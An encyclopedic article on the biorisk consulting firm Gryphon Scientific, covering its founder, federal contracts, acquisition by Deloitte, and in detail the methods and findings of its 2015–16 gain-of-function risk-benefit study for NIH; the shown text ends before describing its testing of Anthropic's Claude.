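# Gryphon Scientific: its government biodefense work and its testing of Anthropic's Claude

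## What was Gryphon Scientific, and whom did it work for before 2023?

Gryphon Scientific was a small American consulting firm that assessed biological risks, mostly for the US government. Rocco Casagrande, a biologist and former United Nations weapons inspector, founded it in 2005. Its offices were in Takoma Park, Maryland, just outside Washington. The consulting and accounting company Deloitte bought it in April 2024. The firm is known mainly for two pieces of work. In 2015 and 2016 it studied the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger traits) for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and in 2023 it tested whether Anthropic's AI model, Claude, could help someone misuse biology. Its lesser-known work consisted of laboratory risk assessments, policy reviews, disease-tracking tools and training courses, nearly all for federal agencies.

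### Terms

Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release in laboratory work, such as a technician pricking a finger on an infected needle. Biosecurity means preventing theft, sabotage or deliberate misuse of biological materials and knowledge, such as an employee taking a vial home to sell. It includes information risk, the danger that published or supplied knowledge helps someone cause harm. Biodefense covers detecting a biological threat, responding to it and tracing it to its source.

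A large language model is a computer program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Red-teaming a model means trying to draw harmful output from it, to find its dangers before others do. Testers have to compare any danger they find with an alternative, called the baseline. The baseline for a modified virus might be the unmodified virus, and the baseline for a person using a model might be the same person with only the internet. Uplift is the extra ability the person gains over that baseline. Suppose students with a search engine answer 50 of 100 biology questions, and similar students who also have a model answer 65. The baseline is 50 questions and the uplift is 15. A model that gives alarming facts may still provide no uplift if a search engine would have found them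 as quickly.

Former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded the San Francisco company Anthropic in 2021 with a declared focus on AI safety. Anthropic released its large language model, Claude, in March 2023, at first mainly to businesses and developers who applied for access.

### The founder, the firm and its sale

Casagrande earned an undergraduate degree in chemistry and biology at Cornell and a doctorate in experimental biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to a speaker's biography titled *Rocco Casagrande*. From December 2002 to March 2003, the last months before the US invasion, he was a UN biological weapons inspector in Iraq, where he took part in more than 50 inspections and ran the UN's biological analysis laboratory. He also led a team that built and tested real-time detectors for biological agents at Surface Logix, a Boston biotechnology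 company. In a short profile also titled *Rocco Casagrande*, the think tank CSIS treats the Iraq post as the start of his public-sector career.

Casagrande was Gryphon's managing director for much of its life. By April 2023 he was board chair, and he testified before a House committee in that role (Casagrande (2023), *Testimony Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*). The new title suggests that he had handed over the daily running of the firm by then, though he still spoke for it. In autumn 2023 Margaret Rush was chief scientific officer and interim head of data science.

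Gryphon stayed small, but its federal contracts were large for a company of its size. Built In's *Gryphon Scientific*, an undated company profile, gives a headcount of 62 and describes the staff as life scientists and health researchers. G2Xchange, a contract-data service, puts the total value of Gryphon's prime contracts, those it held directly with an agency, at $72.8 million. Although the firm is best known for a study for NIH, defense and emergency-management offices made up about 62 percent of that total: Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative arm (30.9 percent), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (20.65 percent) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (10.4 percent). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came fourth, at 9.82 percent. Gryphon also did some work as a subcontractor, which these figures leave out.

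Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April 2024 that it had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon Scientific, LLC, and that the firm's team would join Deloitte. Deloitte's consulting subsidiary made the purchase. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024) reported that the parties did not disclose the terms. The announcement listed Casagrande as founder and executive chairman.

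### Risk assessments before 2015

In May 2015 Casagrande presented his plan for the gain-of-function study to the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). His slides, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2015), list four earlier projects as the firm's credentials. The best documented is a pair of risk assessments for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a high-security federal laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, that studies livestock diseases. Gryphon did these with another contractor, Signature Science.

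The client was the Department of Homeland Security, and the question was how likely a dangerous pathogen was to escape by accident. Congress barred the department from committing construction money until the National Research Council, the working arm of the US national academies, had reviewed the assessment. When the first assessment, in 2010, fell short, Congress ordered a second and imposed the same restriction. Both assessments excluded terrorism and other malicious acts, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment*.

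The 2010 assessment implied a 70 percent chance that an escape of foot-and-mouth virus would start an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. The 2012 version added up 142 possible events, from worker error to tornadoes, and put the chance of any accidental release over the same period at about 0.11 percent, or 1 in 46,000 per year. The second figure is more than 600 times lower, even though it includes releases that would not lead to an outbreak.

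The National Research Council's reviewers did not believe the second number. Their *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012) called the new version a substantial improvement and accepted that better building plans might explain part of the drop, but objected to the assumptions fed into otherwise acceptable methods. A risk model of this kind multiplies probabilities along a chain of events in which a worker makes a mistake, a filter fails, enough virus gets out, and an animal is exposed. If an analyst sets three of those probabilities ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, even though no single figure looks outrageous. The reviewers found several such optimistic values, including a human error rate in one pathway that was several times lower than that of similar workers in similar facilities. They also faulted the model for treating all events as independent.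 Multiplying the separate probabilities of two failures understates the chance of both happening when a single event, such as a storm, can cause both.

The reviewers also thought the assessment exaggerated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, which it rated about 20 times more likely to cause a release than everyday operations. Overall, they still concluded that it underestimated the risk and remained inadequate. It is hard to tell how much responsibility Gryphon bears for these flaws, because Casagrande listed the assessments as joint work with Signature Science and the reviewers addressed the department and its contractors together. But he cited the project to the NSABB as a credential three years after the Council published its review.

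The other three projects on the slide are much weaker evidence, because Casagrande gave each only a line and no results. Gryphon supported the writing of federal guidance for companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. It also built a risk-benefit method for judging the contents of the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of emergency medicines and supplies, and another for setting triage priorities after a nuclear attack. These last two projects weighed harms and benefits together, as NIH had also asked for with gain-of-function research.

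### Policy, China and the pandemic

The 2018 biosecurity roadmap instead examined the government's own rules. The project mapped US policies as they stood in 2017 and traced how each affected the others. DiEuliis (2018) introduced it in *Roadmap for Implementing Biosecurity and Biodefense Policy in the United States*, written for the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, in June 2018, as the administration was finishing a new National Biodefense Strategy. A summary in Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, an archive of the firm's papers on a biodefense website, describes the project as the first analysis of the whole policy landscape as a system but does not name a client.

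The roadmap's main finding was that US biodefense policies fall into two groups, one meant to stop theft and misuse and the other meant to build the capacity to detect and respond to threats. According to a later journal version, *Biodefense Policy Analysis*, policies within a group tend to reinforce each other but can work against policies in the other group. For example, a rule that restricts access to a dangerous pathogen also slows the laboratory trying to make a vaccine for it. The analysts found that the rules concentrated on lists of pathogens and toxins and did little to address fast-changing biotechnologies.

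Gryphon worked with Rhodium Group, a research firm, on a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report, submitted in February 2019, examined how far American and other foreign companies had helped build China's biotechnology industry and what this meant for the US economy and national security. Pandora Report's summary attributes the industry's rapid growth to Chinese government policy and growing foreign involvement, and mentions recommendations for protecting the American industry. Gryphon's Mark Kazmierczak covered the same subject in testimony to the Commission that July (Kazmierczak 2019, *Exploring the Growing U.S. Reliance on China's Biotech and Pharmaceutical Products*).

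Much of the firm's later government work was in practical public health, and COVID-19 prompted a good deal of it. Deloitte lists these projects by client.

| Client | Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | Inform workplace safety early in the pandemic | Screened nearly 200,000 publication titles, June 2020 to October 2021 | More than 2,600 summaries; journal papers on workplace transmission and workplace violence |
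| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Predict the spread of COVID-19 between countries | Software tool, with a module for new diseases | A working tool; no accuracy figures given |
| National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences | Protect first responders from infection at work | Training materials, including use of protective equipment | Materials produced with grant money; no figures on their use given |
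| CDC | Increase testing capacity in an emergency | National survey of clinical laboratories, January to September 2021, then meetings with laboratories | First nationally representative picture of the sector |
| State Department | Protect high-containment laboratories in Africa and Southeast Asia from cyberattack | Risk-assessment tool built with local laboratory experts; regional workshops | Training and a review article |

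Most entries in the last column list what Gryphon delivered, so they don't show whether workplaces became safer or testing faster. They do show that the firm was used to reading large amounts of scientific literature and turning it into something a non-specialist official could act on. Its training work also predates the pandemic. In 2011 Gryphon won a small-business award totaling $408,415 for *Develop and Test a Suite of Training Products on Biodisasters*, which Joan Frances Mullen led. The training was for construction and clean-up crews called to disasters, whose poor preparation had become obvious at the World Trade Center site.

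For the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, Gryphon built a system that used a large language model to help find and answer vaccine misinformation. Rush described it in October 2023 to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services (Rush 2023, *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*). One part of the system collected Twitter posts about COVID-19, influenza and vaccines, and used a classifier to flag suspected misinformation. For the other part, Gryphon converted about 3,500 publications into text and stored passages as embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when passages have similar meanings. Given a false claim, the system retrieved the passages closest in meaning and had a language model use them to write a short explanation with sources. Restricting the model to a fixed set of publications was meant to keep it from making things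 up.

Rush gave no start date or error rates. She described a working web prototype and a project still under development, so it is unclear how much of this experience Gryphon had when it began testing Claude. She also used the talk to seek partners, which is a reason to discount her statement that government and industry already recognised the firm as an expert on the dangers of language models.

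### How fast do new techniques reach amateurs?

The Gryphon research closest to the later questions about AI appeared in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (Jackson, Sumner and colleagues, 2019) examined how long a new laboratory technique stays in the hands of a few well-funded specialists before people with little training or money can use it. All eight authors worked at Gryphon. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the work through a contract with Battelle Memorial Institute, a large research contractor.

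The paper examined 22 techniques that molecular biologists now use widely, from protein purification, which it dated to 1937, to CRISPR gene editing, from 2012. For each technique, the authors searched publications, company histories, government reports and course materials for the dates of milestones such as the first repetition in another laboratory, the first commercial kit or equipment, the first company to offer the technique as a paid service and the first university laboratory class. Anyone can check these dates. The paper also rated, more subjectively, the skill and money a person would have needed at each stage, on a scale of very high, high, medium and low. Low skill meant no training beyond secondary-school biology, and medium skill meant a bachelor's degree or the equivalent. Low finance meant that a person needed no established facility. The ratings depended on the authors' expertise,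 which the paper acknowledged could introduce systematic error.

Next they plotted the year each technique was invented against how many years it took to reach a given milestone, and fitted an exponential curve. They extended the curve to make a forecast for techniques not yet invented.

| Milestone | Median wait in the sample (years) | Forecast for a technique from 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Variation the curve explains (R²) |
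|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale as kit or equipment | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| Usable with medium skill | 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Available as a paid service | 16 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Taught in university laboratories | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| Usable with low finance | 12 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Usable with low skill | 13 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.63 |

The headline claim that the wait is under four and a half years now and will be under three and a half by 2030 comes from the two bottom rows. The low-skill curve, reconstructed from the published forecasts, gives a wait of roughly 4.3 × e^(−0.0265 × (Y − 2020)) years, where Y is the year of invention. The wait falls by about 2.6 percent with each later year of invention and halves about every 26 years.

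The paid-service row deserves more notice than the headline because it has the best fit and the steepest decline in the table. It also describes a way around the skill barrier, because someone who cannot perform a technique may be able to buy it if they can afford it. Jackson and colleagues made the same point, and thought such people might not need to wait for the technique itself to become cheap or easy.

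The direction of the forecast seems solid, since waits of 24 to 40 years were common for techniques from before 1970 and the low-skill waits for those from after 1990 are all 12 years or less. The exact figures are less reliable. Three techniques in the sample date from after 2000, all of them genome-editing methods. CRISPR reached low-skill users in four years. The paper reports no evidence of low-skill use for the other two, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, so the calculation leaves them out. A paper published in 2019 also could not show a fifteen-year wait for a technique invented in 2012. The recent end of the curve, where the forecast starts, therefore includes only techniques that reached low-skill users quickly.

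Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and judged it minor, because the trend held across the whole period. They also pointed out that missing an early document would cause the opposite error, dating a milestone too late and making progress look slower than it was. Both points are fair, but neither makes up for the missing cases. They also took a technique's appearance in a school or university class as a sign that people with few resources could carry it out. A student in a class has a teacher, a tested protocol and working equipment. Doing the same thing alone is harder, and the study could not show how much harder.

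Beumer (2021) objected to the paper's vocabulary in *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*. Beumer accepted the finding that techniques spread faster but disputed that this amounts to democratization, a word social scientists reserve for giving the public a say in which technologies get developed and how. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had meant only the dictionary sense of making something available to all.

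### Private money

Little of Gryphon's recorded work was privately funded. The one clear case is a study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. US rules on pathogen research depend largely on who funds it and which pathogen is involved, so private laboratories face less oversight than government or university ones. According to Deloitte's summary, Gryphon combined several data sources and estimated that about a quarter of all US research on human pathogens fell into this gap in oversight.

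People at the firm also published opinion and policy papers, for which Pandora Report's collection names no sponsor. In 2019 Casagrande proposed a federal programme of research into how laboratory accidents happen, at a cost of about $10 million a year. Papers from 2022 called for a single national agency for biological risk and set out 19 concepts for managing it. In congressional testimony in April 2023, Casagrande raised his proposal to $60 million a year for research, standards, training and staff, which he put at about one percent of NIAID's budget. He complained that nobody had good data on which safety measures work and which are "theater". Gryphon sold biosafety studies and could expect to bid for some of that money, but his complaint may well be right.

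Another paper from 2022 remained a draft for lack of funds. It proposed six yes-or-no questions that non-specialist reviewers could use to judge the greatest public-health benefit a pathogen experiment might bring. The questions were based on the idea that research on a virus already circulating in people or domestic animals can help more, and so justifies more risk, than research on one unlikely to arise naturally.

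## How did Gryphon measure the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research?

NIH had asked Gryphon in 2015 whether an experiment could do enough good to justify its danger, which was also the question behind that draft. Gryphon answered mainly by estimating how much riskier a modified virus would be than the unmodified one, without giving a firm figure for how likely either was to start a pandemic. It calculated the risk from accidents, used both calculation and judgement to assess the risk from deliberate misuse, and described the benefits almost entirely in words.

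### The commission

The dispute began with two 2012 papers showing that H5N1, a bird influenza virus, could pass between mammals through the air after researchers gave it a small number of mutations. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended such experiments that year while the government worked out how to fund and supervise them. According to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), safety incidents at several federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 revived doubts about how safely laboratories handled pathogens, although the incidents did not involve gain-of-function studies as such.

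On 17 October 2014 the government paused new funding for projects it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them by the respiratory route. Scientists could still test naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to enhance the viruses. The government also asked researchers already doing the restricted work to stop voluntarily, whether or not it funded them.

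The NSABB had to advise on the design of an independent risk-benefit assessment and then recommend how the government should judge individual research proposals. It completed the first task with its *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). The board asked the contractor to consider accidents, theft and sabotage, the spread of the research to more laboratories, misuse of published information, harm to livestock, economic losses and loss of public trust in science. It also asked for real data and established methods where possible, and for ranges that showed how confident the analysts were. The contractor had to address questions even when the data were poor. The board also wanted to know whether safer experiments could produce the same knowledge.

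Gryphon won the $1.1 million contract in March 2015, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. The board approved the framework about two months later, on 5 May. That day, Casagrande presented a plan to staff the study with 14 Gryphon employees and eight people from two subcontractors, Abt Associates and Signature Science. Signature Science was also Gryphon's partner on the Kansas laboratory assessments. The team considered research that might take place over the next five years, and included benefits of that research that would arrive later.

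The study took eight months and produced a 1,001-page draft dated 8 December 2015. The final report followed in April 2016, as Ritterson and Casagrande noted in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). The contract, the plan, a September progress report and the full draft all date from 2015, although Gryphon Scientific's retrospective project page, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016), has 2016 in its title. Gryphon presented and revised its results in 2016.

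The analysts relied on published research and interviews. Gryphon Scientific's *Additional Interview Data* (2016) counts 86 interviewees, including senior and junior researchers on influenza and coronaviruses, researchers in other fields, and people from government and industry. Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) has separate sets of questions for laboratory safety officials, staff at local hospitals and clinics, public health officials, and people who study wildlife and farm animals.

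Gryphon left out some of what the board had asked for. In September 2015 Casagrande told the board that the study would deal only with human health. He thought there was too little information to estimate what a new strain would do to poultry and pigs, or to the economy. He added that unmodified bird influenza was already so contagious and deadly in poultry that modified strains probably added little risk. The study would also leave out how American policy on this research might affect other countries.

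Gryphon did take up a request to estimate how far the research might spread. The analysts judged from publication records that about 40 American groups had the ability and enough related interest to do gain-of-function work. They also traced three earlier lines of research to see how many laboratories had adopted them. One barely spread, and the most widely adopted reached about 30 groups in the United States and 70 worldwide. These figures are rough. The same slides put the number of American laboratories at the second-highest safety level at roughly 300, but two years later Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that nobody seemed to know how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

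### From a laboratory accident to a pandemic

A laboratory accident can cause a pandemic only if someone becomes infected, the infection spreads outside the laboratory, and local health authorities fail to contain the outbreak. Gryphon modelled these stages separately because a modification that makes one of them more likely may have no effect on the others.

Gryphon used fault trees for the first stage. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as an infected worker, and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong first. As in the Kansas assessments, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must happen together. If any one of several routes would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when the numbers are small. As an invented example, suppose an animal bites a worker in 1 session out of 100, the bite goes through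 the glove 1 time in 10, and the worker fails to treat the wound 1 time in 5. This route leads to an untreated bite in 2 of every 10,000 sessions. If a second route has a chance of 1 in 10,000, the total is 3 in 10,000.

Gryphon took its method from industries with a longer history of studying disasters. The study's bibliography, archived as Gryphon Scientific's *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2024), cites a 1981 fault-tree handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and guidelines on chemical hazards. Gryphon drew its list of accidents from incident reports and earlier laboratory assessments. The list included spills, animal bites, needle injuries, badly handled waste, shipping mistakes, floods and earthquakes.

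Most of the branches in these trees depend on people. People fail more often than equipment, and they can make an accident much worse by panicking or not reporting it. In one set of scenarios, Ritterson and Casagrande put the chance of someone responding wrongly to an airflow alarm at about 30 times the chance of the exhaust fan failing. But they found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. They took the rest from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. Workers in those industries may not make mistakes at the same rate as laboratory workers, so these borrowed rates are probably the weakest part of the accident model.

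They also criticised earlier laboratory assessments "done by others" for ignoring human error or applying one flat rate to every kind of mistake. Their example of a flat rate is the 2012 Kansas assessment, which Gryphon itself had worked on. The firm had evidently changed its method, though the article does not mention its part in the older assessment.

Few of the inputs had exact values, so Gryphon used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. This produces a spread of results instead of a single number. If most of the results are close together, the uncertainty in the inputs has little effect on the outcome. Some of the input ranges came from interviews, for example on how often a laboratory ran animal experiments and how many animals it infected. Casagrande said the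 firm asked only researchers these questions because nobody else knew the answers.

The second stage covers what happens once an infection leaves the laboratory. Gryphon used a branching-process model developed by James Lloyd-Smith of the University of California, Los Angeles, who also advised on its use. The model follows an outbreak person by person, with each case producing a random number of new ones. It depends on two numbers, R0 and k. R0 is the average number of people each case infects, and k describes how evenly those infections are distributed among cases. Most people infect one or two others when k is high, but when it is low, most infect nobody and a few infect many.

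The second number matters because outbreaks begin with only a few people. Two diseases could both have an R0 of 2 and still spread differently. In the first, every patient infects exactly two others, so the outbreak always grows. In the second, nine patients out of ten infect nobody and the tenth infects twenty, so an outbreak that starts with one patient ends with that patient nine times out of ten. SARS and MERS behave more like the second disease and influenza more like the first, though influenza patients also vary in how many people they infect.

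The model treated laboratory workers separately from other residents, since a worker whose employer monitors and isolates her after an accident is less likely to pass on an infection. It also included measures that health authorities might take early in an outbreak. Casagrande reported that even with the most contagious influenza viruses, only a small minority of laboratory accidents cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks lead to a pandemic.

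For the third stage, worldwide spread, Gryphon adapted an influenza model that the US health department and the CDC already used to plan their responses. This kind of model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered, and calculates how many move from one group to the next each day. It treats children and elderly people separately because they spread disease and suffer from it differently. The original covered only the United States, but Gryphon ran it for several world regions, using local figures for age, household size, class size and vaccination. Casagrande said that the model's best guess for deaths from seasonal influenza, 40,000, agreed with historical data. This agreement supports the model's use for seasonal influenza but cannot confirm its predictions about a virus that has never circulated.

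Gryphon used a cruder method for bird influenza. It had planned to model how a modified strain would move between wild birds, domestic birds and people, but gave up because too much was unknown. According to the September slides, if a strain that could spread only among birds escaped, the analysts would assume that it started an outbreak causing between 0 and 1,000 human cases, with every number in that range equally likely. The range came from past outbreaks, and an outbreak of a modified virus might fall outside it.

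### Why the results are ratios

Gryphon defined the risk of an accident as a product:

risk = chance of an infection × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak

It then compared the result for a modified virus with that for an unmodified, or wild-type, virus. Ritterson and Casagrande say that the firm's brief also included measuring absolute risk, such as the probability of an escape per year, but that it could measure only relative risk because of the missing data. The final report has only four pages on how one might support an absolute estimate.

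A ratio is useful when the inputs are poor. If laboratory workers make four times as many mistakes as Gryphon assumed, the estimated risks of working with the modified and unmodified viruses are both four times too low, and dividing one by the other removes the error. Casagrande said in February 2016 that the relative approach had "cancelled out" much of the uncertainty. An error cancels out only if it affects both estimates equally. If researchers handle the modified virus in a stricter laboratory, with different equipment and procedures, an error in the figures for that equipment remains in the ratio.

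Gryphon also chose unmodified viruses as the baseline because many alternatives to gain-of-function research use them. The same comparison therefore shows how much safety a scientist would gain by switching to one of those alternatives.

The most detailed published figures are for the first factor, the chance of a laboratory infection. They show how this chance differs between viruses, with work on seasonal influenza as the baseline. American laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels, of which level 4 is the strictest.

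| Virus | Biosafety level | Relative chance of a laboratory infection | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 2 | 1 (by definition) | none |
| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Avian influenza | 3 | 0.43 (mostly birds) | 0.21–0.90 |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the Monte Carlo results, so nine in ten runs fell inside them. They reflect only the uncertainty the analysts put into the model. If every error rate taken from nuclear power is wrong for biology, the true figure could lie outside the range.

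The figures in this table are relative to seasonal influenza, which is set at 1. If laboratories have one seasonal-influenza infection every ten years, the table implies one pandemic-influenza infection every hundred years, and if they have one every thousand years, it implies one every ten thousand. The 0.10 for pandemic influenza does not show that the virus is ten times less infectious, because that work is done at level 3, which adds protection that level 2 lacks, most importantly for breathing. Most of the avian figure comes from infections of wild birds, so it is not comparable with the others as a measure of danger to staff.

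The table also leaves out everything that happens after the first infection. MERS comes last because a worker is least likely to catch it, regardless of how deadly it might be. No row compares a modified virus with its unmodified version. On that point, Gryphon found that the only modification that significantly increased the chance of a dangerous laboratory infection was one that made a virus grow to higher concentrations than any natural strain reaches. The other modifications affected the later stages.

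An invented example shows how the three factors combine. Suppose researchers study a modified virus under strict containment. Compared with ordinary work on the unmodified virus, a laboratory infection is one-tenth (0.10) as likely. After an infection, the outbreak is 3 times as likely to escape local control, and a global outbreak would do 5 times as much harm. The relative risk is 0.10 × 3 × 5 = 1.5, or 50 percent more than the baseline. Under ordinary containment, the first factor would be 1 and the relative risk would be 15. In this example, strict containment offsets much of the added risk from the modified virus, but not all of it.

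In February 2016, Casagrande used a real example to show how reviewers could use the report to judge a single proposal. They would describe the virus, identify which of its traits the experiment could change, look up how those changes would affect escape and global consequences, and multiply the two effects. For one kind of altered seasonal influenza strain, the changes increased escape by 2 to 3 times and global consequences by 10 times, so the risk rose by about 20 to 30 times. He had earlier said that stricter containment might make up for the added risk of modified seasonal strains. If containment reduced infections tenfold, as in the invented example, this strain would still be two or three times as risky as the baseline.

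The figure is also uncertain because seasonal influenza kills people every year, and nobody knows whether deaths from a laboratory outbreak would add to those deaths or partly replace them.

This procedure depends on reviewers knowing how an experiment would change a virus's behaviour in people. Scientists measure transmissibility in ferrets or other animals, and Casagrande said that it was impossible to translate an increase among caged ferrets into a particular R0 for a human city. Gryphon's model estimates the consequences if a virus becomes more contagious by a given amount, but reviewers can only make an educated guess about whether a planned experiment would have that effect. Casagrande also warned that the study changed one trait at a time, although traits often change together.

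### Theft and sabotage

Gryphon divided biosecurity into two problems that needed different methods. One was a hostile act at a laboratory, such as an employee stealing a virus. The other was the misuse of the research findings, which could happen without anyone going near a laboratory.

For hostile acts, the analysts first sorted past incidents by who was responsible and what they had done. They then reviewed the legal requirements and security measures that could prevent such acts. Comparing the two gave them a list of plausible threats, and they matched each threat to an accident with similar results. For example, they could use the same outbreak models for a stolen virus that secretly infects a member of the public as for an accidental infection. Gryphon called this part "semi-quantitative" because the analysts used judgement to list the threats and calculated the rest.

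The list rested on less evidence than the original plan had suggested. In May 2015 Casagrande said that this method typically relied on classified data. By September the team said its review of threats was based on incidents in the public record, which would leave out thefts and plots that the authorities kept secret.

Nobody could calculate how often a hostile act would occur, so Gryphon calculated how often one would need to occur to carry as much expected harm as accidents. For an act that secretly infected a member of the public, this was once every 50 to 200 years, based on the historical rate of laboratory infections. How an outbreak began makes little difference once it is under way, so such an infection is more dangerous than an accident only because of what happens in the first few days. An employer that knows of an accident can monitor and isolate the worker, whereas a member of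 the public with an unexplained fever goes to work and takes the bus.

The figure of one such infection every 50 to 200 years is a threshold, not a forecast. Casagrande argued that biosecurity deserved as much consideration as biosafety, given how often thefts of animals, equipment or virus stocks had happened. The official minutes of the January meeting, NSABB (2016), record a stronger claim from him, that security breaches pose at least as much risk as accidents. The calculation better supports the weaker claim, because a theft does not necessarily infect anyone, so thefts can't be counted as covert infections. Still, the threshold is low enough that even rare covert infections could reach it.

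### When is published knowledge a risk?

Gryphon held that publishing gain-of-function research could create an information risk only if the knowledge had a harmful use that the unmodified virus did not already offer and the methods were not yet public. If the methods were already in print, Gryphon treated the risk as "already realized" and counted none as remaining. The analysts also considered how simple the methods were and which hostile groups would have both the ability and the desire to use them.

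Gryphon measured information risk against the existing scientific literature. A paper that repeats an alarming published method adds no such risk, while a less alarming paper with a new method might add a good deal. Gryphon concluded that little information risk remained for influenza, because researchers had already published the relevant methods. It found significant remaining risk for coronaviruses, although a lack of suitable laboratory models held back that research. Studies of other transmissible pathogens could easily create information risk as well.

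The rule is useful because it stops people from treating every frightening fact as a new danger. But a published method may be scattered across several papers or usable only by a trained molecular biologist, and Gryphon's own tables marked some of the influenza methods this way. A clearer or simpler account could then help someone even if it contained no new facts. The same problem came up when the firm tested Claude.

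In the May 2015 plan, Casagrande intended to ask whether publishing additional routes to a dangerous pathogen might increase the risk of misuse, even when none of them offered anything unique. He also planned to examine how far practical know-how limited who could use the information. The January 2016 summary still considers skill, but its basic rule treats the first publication as decisive. That made the results much easier to state but probably understated what later publications could add to the risk.

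### Comparing the benefits

Gryphon's analysts began the benefit assessment with gaps in scientific knowledge and public health. For each gap, they listed the kinds of research that might help fill it, including approaches that did not enhance a pathogen. They then asked which approach would work better or faster, and what else would have to happen before anyone benefited.

At the time, for example, the first doses of a pandemic vaccine would not have been ready until at least six months into a pandemic. One solution was to make vaccine viruses grow better, which could involve gain-of-function research. Others were to stretch the supply with ingredients that allow smaller doses, build faster production systems, or develop a vaccine that works against many strains. Each solution had obstacles. Regulators might have to license the altered vaccine virus, for instance, and they had licensed only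 one pandemic vaccine with a dose-sparing ingredient.

The board had asked how likely these benefits were. Casagrande and his colleagues did not estimate probabilities, but they described the obstacles to the benefits to give a rough idea of which were most likely. They also collected the arguments for and against gain-of-function research from the published debate, contacted every author who had made one, and tried to confirm or refute each argument.

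The results were more favourable to the research for some purposes than for others.

| Purpose | Value of gain-of-function research | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Producing influenza vaccine | Critical for making enough effective vaccine | None that would improve production in the near term |
| Developing new antiviral drugs and getting them approved | Critical for both influenza and coronaviruses | No equal substitute for influenza |
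| Judging which animal influenza viruses threaten people | Helpful, especially when a virus first appears | Other data contribute more |
| Recommending treatments for seasonal influenza | Informative | Other approaches can also help |
| Studying how coronaviruses adapt to new species | Some unique benefits | Other approaches can also help |

Gryphon also considered some coronavirus research critical because it could produce laboratory animals that develop a disease like the human one. Scientists have trouble testing drugs and vaccines without such animals.

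The interviews may have biased these judgements. In the discussion recorded by NSABB, Gryphon's Corey Meyer said the researchers it had interviewed used both gain-of-function methods and alternatives. People who used only alternatives had mostly not responded to the firm's requests. Scientists who choose to do an experiment can explain its value well, but they are also likely to think it worth doing. Checking their arguments against the literature would have corrected some of this bias, though critics at the same meeting still thought Gryphon had overstated the benefits.

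### What Gryphon concluded

Gryphon found that gain-of-function research varied too much for a single judgement. Some modifications didn't change the risk of a pandemic, and some reduced it. Those that increased it did so mainly by making a virus more contagious, more lethal or harder to control, and the greatest concern was a virus that was both highly contagious and highly lethal. The same change could raise the risk much more in one virus than in another, because some natural strains already spread so well that making them more contagious adds little risk.

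The effect could also depend on where people lived. Resistance to antiviral drugs, for example, made an outbreak worse only in richer countries that held large stocks of the drugs.

Better growth was the only trait that increased the chance of a laboratory infection, and it also had the clearest benefit, which was in vaccine research. The risk came from making a virus grow beyond the highest natural level, which Gryphon saw little need to do, while the benefit came from improving strains that grew poorly. A rule against all research on viral growth would have stopped both kinds of experiment, which is why it helps to judge them separately.

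Some conclusions changed between the draft and the final version. The draft's summaries often used the 1918 pandemic influenza virus as the point of comparison. Casagrande explained that there had been little talk of stopping work on the natural 1918 virus, so the team treated its risk as a reasonable stand-in for the most that society would allow. After the January meeting, the analysts accounted for the fact that many people now had some protection against it from exposure to the 2009 pandemic strain. The 1918 virus was then no longer the riskiest natural strain, which changed the result of every comparison between it and the modified viruses.

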